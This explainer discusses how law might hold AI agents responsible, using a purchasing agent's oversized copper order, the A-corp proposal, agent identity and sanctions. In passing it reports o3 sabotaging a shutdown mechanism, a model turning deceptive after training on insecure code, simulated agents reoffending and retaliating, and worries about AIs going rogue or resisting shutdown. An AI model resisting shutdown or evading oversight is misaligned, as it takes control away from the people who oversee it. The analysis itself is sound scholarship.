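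Common advice to companies makes this more likely. The article quotes a recommendation in MIT Sloan Management Review to "name a human accountable for every decision", alongside another to govern the whole system, including its developers. The first is much easier to follow. The article also describes interviews with 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management. Some had to explain decisions that an AI system had made and they couldn't change, such as refusing a loan. The researchers chose contrasting cases and interviewed only workers, so the study can't show how common this is.

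The purchasing manager, whose account signed the agent's credential, could easily end up in that position. If the logs are missing, his signature may be the only record left inside the company, and he could not show that he had asked for a $50,000 limit.

British law on self-driving cars suggests a fairer approach. According to interface, it moves liability from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer once the vehicle reaches a certain level of autonomy. A manager who could have set a firm limit in the signing service but neglected to should answer for that. A manager who could only click "approve" on hundreds of orders a day had little more control than a passenger in a self-driving car.

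## Can the AI agent itself be held responsible?

Holding only people and companies responsible can leave the blame with someone like the purchasing manager, who had little control over what the agent did. Some legal scholars therefore want the law to also act on AI agents directly. But to hold the wholesaler's agent responsible for the copper order, a court would first have to decide what "the agent" refers to. It could be the instance that signed the order, the model's weights, the character the developer trained into the model, the agent together with its stored memory, or the account or legal entity that holds the signing key.

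### Five candidates

The table shows what would happen to responsibility for the order in four situations.

| Candidate | Someone deletes the instance that signed | Two copies were running and only one signed | The notes move to a new model | The developer updates the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | Nothing is left to hold responsible | Only the copy that signed is responsible | The new instance is not responsible | Instances of the updated model are not responsible |
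| Weights | Still responsible | Both copies count as the culprit | The old model stays responsible | Unclear, since the numbers have changed |
| Trained character | Still responsible | Both copies count as the culprit | Depends on whether the new model has the same character | Depends on whether the character survives |
| Agent with stored memory | Responsible if its notes survive | One agent if the copies share notes, two if they don't | Responsibility moves with the notes | Still responsible |
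| Account or legal entity | Still responsible | Responsible for what either copy does | Still responsible | Still responsible |

Of the candidates, the instance most clearly placed the copper order, but it has usually stopped running by the time anyone complains. The weights last longer, but other customers' agents run on them too, so holding the weights responsible would also mean blaming agents such as a hospital's scheduling system for the wholesaler's order. The same problem applies to the trained character, which those agents also share.

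An agent with its own notes looks more like a lasting individual, because it has a history that no other customer's agent shares. But notes are easy to copy and erase. If the notes identified the responsible agent, a competitor could steal them, load them into its own agent, and make that agent responsible for an order it never placed. The wholesaler could also erase them, and the responsible agent would no longer exist. The account does best in the table, but that is mainly because people define it by keeping records, and the account itself doesn't decide anything.

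Philosophers face a similar choice when they ask what chatbot users are talking to. David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that it is a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. As Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?*, he rules out the model itself because it doesn't change during a conversation and behaves very differently in different ones. He also rules out a particular computer, because one conversation can run in New York, then Texas, then California, and each machine serves many conversations at once. That leaves the model as it runs in a single conversation. Since some services switch models partway through, Chalmers settles on a "thread", a series of such runs in which each takes over the conversation from the last.

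Beckmann and Butlin accept most of this but think a change of model probably brings a new mind. As a model processes text, it stores intermediate results that later steps draw on. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, processing the 101st piece of text draws on 64,000 of these results. Some of them carry something like an intention. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "grab it", it represented the word "rabbit" before it began writing. If another model took over after the line's first words, "His hunger", it would have to read the transcript and form its own plan, and might end the line with "habit" instead.

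On either view, the April instance isn't the entity that signed the copper order, because it started in a fresh session. The views would differ if the wholesaler had kept the March session open and switched models late that month. On Chalmers's view, the supplier would still be dealing with the same entity in April, while on Beckmann and Butlin's, it would probably be dealing with a new one that had read the old one's transcript.

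Beckmann and Butlin also take seriously the idea that a mind might be a character that a model adopts. They describe an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave harmful or deceptive answers to half of a set of unrelated questions, while versions trained on secure code gave no such answers. So one set of weights can produce at least two fairly stable characters, and the character that broke a rule might not be the one that later apologises for it.

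The purchasing manager can't tell from writing style alone whether the April instance is the same individual as the March one. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) distinguishes recognising an AI's character from re-identifying an individual. Asking the instance wouldn't help much either. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026), researchers trained models to take "I" to mean their weights, a single instance, their whole model family, a goal or a set of preferences. An agent that says "I placed that order" may only be applying the definition of "I" it learned.

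These theories were mostly designed to locate minds, and they favour entities that don't last long enough to be sued. A court needs a defendant that still exists when the case is heard, and preferably one that can pay damages.

### The argument for sanctioning agents

Arbel and colleagues rest their case for thick identity, which would let the law hold agents themselves to account, on three premises:

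1. Holding humans liable leaves gaps, because humans can't foresee or supervise everything their agents do.
2. AI agents respond to incentives.
3. Incentives work only if they fall on a stable target whose goals led to the act.

If these are true, the law needs a way to pick out lasting AI agents and sanction them.

They support the first premise with a comparison. If a Wal-Mart employee went on a murderous rampage, it would be perverse if the law could punish only Wal-Mart. The company might have hired carefully and had no way of knowing what the employee planned, whereas the employee could have chosen not to kill anyone. Similarly, an AI agent makes many decisions that its owner never sees, and supervising them all would defeat the purpose of having an agent. The owner may also be dead, bankrupt or abroad.

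To support the second premise, they point out that agents already adapt to obstacles and costs. An agent that finds a program too slow on an old computer will move the work elsewhere. A fine is another cost, so a competent agent that knows about it should take it into account if it would interfere with the agent's goals. They don't claim that agents feel fear or pain.

The third premise rests on a story about identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either of them misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. But if each twin is happy as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes, and the law can deter them only by punishing both. Whom the law should punish therefore depends on how the twins' goals are connected. Two instances of one model could be like either pair of twins, and counting the instances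 doesn't show which.

### A corporation run by AI

Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", instead of trying to work out which instances share goals. Humans would own the A-corp and AIs would run it. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. A public registry would list its owners and public keys.

Each official act would have to carry a digital certificate that identifies the A-corp. When an owner sets up an A-corp, an AI manager receives the master key and can issue narrower permissions to other AIs. If the copper order had gone through an A-corp, the manager might have given a purchasing instance permission to spend up to $50,000. The supplier's system would have checked the registry and rejected an order for $180,000. If the manager had set no limit, the order would have bound the A-corp, which couldn't argue that an instance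 had exceeded its authority. The instances inside an A-corp have no separate legal identity.

Arbel and colleagues make the more ambitious claim that A-corps would become coherent agents. An AI needs money and computing power to pursue almost any goal, so one that controls an A-corp's resources has a reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals. They imagine one instance of Claude trying to book a flight to Istanbul and another trying to book one to Copenhagen. If the first holds the master key, it might let the second research taxi prices but not buy tickets. An A-corp that shares its keys carelessly would waste its money and eventually be unable to pay for computing power, so the A-corps that survive should be the ones whose parts work towards the same goals.

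This would make an instance's memory unnecessary for deciding who placed an order and who must pay for it, because the certificate identifies the A-corp and the A-corp's funds are still there after the instance has gone. A fine would deter an instance only if it knew, when deciding what to do, that breaking the rule could cost the A-corp money. It could learn this from its instructions or a note about an earlier fine, without remembering the fine itself.

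Arbel and colleagues reply to three objections, one of which is that they treat software as human. They answer that they are only predicting behaviour, and that a system can pursue goals without feeling anything. This seems right, but it makes their case depend on evidence about how agents behave.

Another objection is that an AI might behave well only until it has enough power to go rogue, and that an A-corp would help it gain that power. Proponents reply that A-corps would keep an AI's wealth where courts can see and confiscate it, and that a legal way to prosper makes going rogue less attractive. Other A-corps that benefit from trade would also have a reason to resist a rogue one. These replies are less convincing if the AI expects to win a fight with the authorities.

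The last objection is that A-corps could end up owning much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues answer that the profits of automation will go somewhere, perhaps to a few AI companies, and that governments could tax A-corps and share the money out. They also expect humans to keep the power to vote and to regulate AI, though people who worry about losing control to AI doubt this.

### Would a fine change what an agent does?

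The claim about resources is true in the sense that an agent can't do anything without computing power, but an agent may not care what happens after its task is finished. Suppose the March instance's only goal was to restock copper that day. By the time a court fined the A-corp in May, the instance would have achieved its goal and ended.

In an example with invented numbers, an instance can finish its task by breaking a rule, and finishing is worth $10,000 to its goal. The A-corp then faces a 50% chance of a $40,000 fine, an expected loss of $20,000. An instance that cares about the A-corp's later work as much as its own task will obey the rule, but one that gives later work less than half that weight will break it, because it values the expected loss at less than $10,000.

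Some models seem sensitive to what happens to their copies. Arbel and colleagues cite an experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt described them as the only copy, which would never run again. This suggests that some models treat the survival of other copies as a partial substitute for their own. But it falls well short of showing that a model would protect a corporation's bank balance for the sake of instances that will run next month.

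There is little evidence on how sanctions affect AI agents. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) found that nobody had systematically tested whether deterrence, respect for authority or social norms explain how language models respond to rules. In *Law in Silico* (2025), simulated crime rates fell as researchers increased the perceived severity of punishment. But the model was simulating how people in a given country would behave, so the result doesn't show that a fine would change the model's own conduct.

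*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) describes a more direct test in a simulated town, where agents running on Grok models could steal, assault each other and set fire to buildings. In one study, other agents could report a crime from anywhere, and the system sanctioned the offender once there was proof. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour. One agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions, and offenders went on to target the agents who had reported them. The researchers had modelled the town on an earlier simulation whose agents had three kinds of memory, so forgetting probably doesn't explain the repeat offences.

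Sanctions may have had some effect on the others. When signed records made proof more certain, there were fewer crimes in four of five matched pairs of runs. The study is limited because it used one family of models, the main offender's prompt encouraged its behaviour, and Hyland-Wood and colleagues had helped design the record-keeping system they were testing. Still, the result casts some doubt on the second premise, because an agent whose instructions push it towards crime may treat a sanction as just another event in the story.

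Even if fines don't influence individual agents, A-corps that keep incurring them will run out of money. This could make the market safer without any agent learning anything. But it takes time, and victims suffer the losses meanwhile. It also favours A-corps that are good at avoiding detection, not just those that obey the law.

The owners could weaken the system too. Arbel and colleagues would normally limit an owner's loss to the value of their stake, except in cases of fraud or where the owner set up the A-corp with too little money. They acknowledge in a footnote that an owner might take all of an A-corp's assets as dividends and close it. A supplier owed $180,000 by an A-corp with $5,000 in the bank would be in much the same position as a creditor of any other empty company. Compulsory insurance or a minimum level of funds would protect the supplier more than the A-corp having coherent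 goals.

### When nothing carries the consequence forward

Hu and Rong, in *Some[Body] Must Receive That Pain for Agent Accountability*, argue that A-corps solve the wrong problem. In their view, a sanction makes an agent accountable only if it lastingly changes whatever produces the agent's future behaviour. This requires a bounded thing that receives the sanction, a place where the sanction's effects build up, a process that makes them permanent, and future behaviour that depends on them. They call anything that meets these conditions a "body", which needn't be physical.

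They think current agents fail all four, because anyone can copy, reset or edit an agent and ordinary use doesn't change its weights. Telling an agent it has been punished only adds text to its context, and the effect disappears when that text is gone.

They compare AI agents to patients with damage to a particular part of the brain. In a well-known gambling experiment, these patients could explain which choices were risky but kept making them. An agent might likewise describe a fine accurately but behave as before.

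Hu and Rong's main criticism of A-corps is that a fine takes the corporation's money without changing the AIs that make its decisions. Bankruptcy removes bad A-corps, but the AIs inside them learn nothing from it. An agent that wants to achieve something itself, rather than wanting somebody to achieve it, will value the A-corp only while it is useful to the agent.

This criticism is strong against the idea that A-corps would automatically learn from punishment, but it sets too high a standard in one respect. A note such as "we paid a $40,000 fine for exceeding the limit" can change what the next instance does, as long as the software keeps showing it. Someone could delete the note, just as someone could delete a human company's safety manual. The important question is whether anyone who can delete it would lose by doing so. At the wholesaler, the owners would lose money if the overspending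 happened again, so they have a reason to keep the note.

### The view that only people and companies should answer

Hu and Rong would keep a human responsible for every high-stakes agent for now, but under stricter conditions than most proposals require. The person would need real control over the agent's decisions as it makes them and the power to stop it, and would be liable in proportion to their control. If an agent acts too fast for anyone to supervise, nobody should use it for high-stakes work.

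They illustrate why these conditions matter with a 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. The car had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, but its emergency braking was switched off during testing to avoid erratic behaviour. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation, but neither Uber nor the people who had switched off the braking were held criminally liable.

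The copper agent could meet Hu and Rong's conditions if every order above $50,000 waited for the manager's approval. Smaller orders could go through automatically, because a mistake would cost less.

Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, also gives the agent's owner ultimate responsibility. He analyses a system as a chain in which each part can accept or reject what the previous part offers. The model may propose a terrible order, but the software around it controls whether the order is placed, and the owner decided to use that software. He allows that as agents become more complex, the law could treat them first as artifacts, then like minors, and only later as responsible individuals.

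Punishing AI could also create new dangers. Developers could make penalties work by training agents to value money or freedom. Kolt warns in *Governing AI Agents* (2025) that an agent that wants its own money may come into conflict with the person it works for, and one that wants freedom may resist being switched off. This is a serious problem for A-corps, which work best if the AIs that run them care about keeping the corporation's resources.

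People may want to punish AI anyway. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (2025) argues that punishing developers and users won't necessarily satisfy that desire. It also reports the opposing view of the legal scholars Abbott and Sarch, who accept that punishing an AI could express condemnation and discourage others from building similar products, but think the drawbacks would outweigh these benefits. They would instead require each AI to have an official "responsible person" who faces liability for its crimes. That could work well if the person had real authority over the AI, but very badly if a company could appoint a junior employee.

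### Personhood as a practical tool

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) argues that an AI agent need not be classed as either a person or a tool. It treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society gives to something because doing so is useful. The bundle can vary, so an AI could be subject to sanctions without having a vote, and could make contracts without anyone deciding whether it is conscious.

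Supporters of holding the agent itself responsible take maritime law as their main precedent. A ship can cause great damage while its owner is far away or hidden behind a series of companies. Courts therefore allow claimants to sue the ship itself, even though it can't remember causing the damage. If the owner doesn't appear, the court can have the ship seized and sold to pay the claim.

Leibo and colleagues would apply the same idea to an AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it harmed someone, a court could seize its operating funds or "arrest" its core software. For this to work, the agent needs an "address", their term for a stable way for others to identify it, contact it and impose consequences on it.

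The comparison with a ship fits an agent's money better than its software. A ship is valuable and can't be in two ports at once, so seizing it hurts the owner and secures payment. A copy of an agent's software may be worth almost nothing to a buyer, and another copy could be running elsewhere, so a court would do better to freeze the agent's account.

This approach doesn't add much in the copper case, because the wholesaler has money and chose to use the agent. It is much more useful for an agent with no identifiable owner. Stanford HAI's *When Artificial Agents Lie, Defame, and Defraud, Who Is to Blame?* (2021) had earlier suggested a different threshold, under which society might treat an agent like a corporation or a dangerous animal once its experiences had made it sufficiently unique. But whether there is a gap in responsibility depends on whether the agent has a solvent owner, however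 unique or ordinary the agent is.

### What each purpose of a sanction needs

Whether forgetting matters depends on the purpose of the sanction. If the purpose is to give a wrongdoer what it deserves, the sanction has to fall on the agent that did wrong, and that agent has to be capable of deserving blame. The amnesia cases suggest that a person can deserve punishment without remembering the act, so memory is probably not essential. Although a record can prove what happened, it can't make the April instance the same agent as the March one, or show that either understood that the order was wrong. Giving a wrongdoer what it deserves is therefore the hardest purpose to achieve with an AI agent, even one with perfect memory.

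Deterrence has to work before an act takes place, so an agent that has never broken a rule can be deterred by reading about the penalty. Remembering past penalties doesn't guarantee that an agent will be deterred. Deterrence needs a record of the rule and some continuity of goals, because the agent must care now about a loss that will come later. If the agent doesn't care, a fine may still deter its owner.

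Correction means changing whatever went wrong. An investigator needs a good record to find the cause, and the change has to last, but the agent doesn't need to remember what it did. A firm limit in the signing service, for example, would correct the system even if no instance of the agent learned anything.

Prevention requires even less. It takes away the agent's ability to repeat the act, whatever its goals, so the record only has to show which keys, tools and copies to restrict. In the simulated town, a rule against harmful actions blocked 341 attempted crimes before they took effect, across 18 runs. None succeeded, although the agents apparently kept trying.

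To be compensated, the supplier needs proof of the order and someone who can pay $180,000. The agent's remorse does not help the supplier, and an agent without money cannot repair the loss even if it remembers everything.

### Retraining, revoking, seizing and deleting

Retraining is the only one of these sanctions that changes the model's weights, so it has the best chance of correcting a fault in the model. Usually only the developer can do it, and it would affect every other customer's agents. It can also damage the model. Hu and Rong cite research in which further training reduced models' knowledge to as little as 26% on benchmarks and weakened their safety training. If compaction removed the spending cap, the fault is in the harness, and retraining the model would be an expensive way to fix it.

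Revoking credentials is faster and more precise. If the wholesaler cancels the agent's signing key, no copy of the agent can buy anything with it, including copies that nobody has noticed. The wholesaler could instead lower the limit. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes similar restrictions, such as removing an agent's access to tools or shared memory, or excluding it from a network.

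*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a scheme in which each business that deals with an agent would restrict what the agent may do, in proportion to a proven breach, and lift the restriction once someone had put things right. It is unknown whether disapproval from other agents changes an agent's later conduct, but the restriction would protect people either way. An owner could evade it by registering a new agent with a new key, though linking the restriction to the owner as well would make this harder.

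Seizing funds is the best way to compensate the supplier, if there are any to seize. It deters the owner, and perhaps an AI manager that needs the money. It doesn't stop the agent from making the same mistake with whatever money remains, so a court might also need to lower the agent's spending limit.

The effect of deletion, which some writers compare to capital punishment, depends on what is deleted. Ending an instance achieves little, since it was going to end anyway. Erasing the agent's notes could make matters worse by destroying evidence and any warning they contained. Deleting a model's weights would be drastic for its other users, would prevent investigators from replaying the order, and would fail if copies existed elsewhere. Deletion makes most sense when a particular copy is dangerous and nobody can contain it, and even then investigators should save its records first.

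### Sanctioning a copy that did not act

Suppose two copies of the purchasing agent were running on 3 March. Copy A signed the copper order, while copy B reconciled invoices. Copy A's session has ended, so the wholesaler considers deleting copy B.

Whether this would work depends on its purpose. It could deter copy A only if copy A had known about the threat and cared what happened to copy B, like the twins who share their goals. It could prevent another bad order if copy B also had access to the key and no spending cap, but it wouldn't repair any harm already done.

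A penalty can be effective without being just. Threatening a thief's brother might deter the thief, but the brother would still be innocent. Arbel and colleagues' argument for sanctioning both twins shows when a penalty would be effective, not that both twins deserve it. Sharing weights with an agent that did wrong isn't enough to make another agent guilty, just as Khoury and Matheson's Larry wasn't to blame for his twin's robbery.

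Correcting copy B is easier to justify, because the risk it poses now is reason enough, even if it did nothing wrong. Similarly, a manufacturer that finds faulty brakes in one car recalls every car with the same part. If both copies lost the spending cap in the same way, the wholesaler can restore it in both.

Copy B may have no interests to harm, in which case nobody can treat it unjustly. Only people could then be treated unfairly, such as other customers who lose a useful service because of the wholesaler's order. Philosophers disagree about whether AI systems could have interests, and about whether these would belong to an instance, a persona or something else. The wholesaler can choose a sensible response without resolving this, because cancelling the key would prevent another bad order as effectively as deleting copy B, and copy B could finish the invoices.
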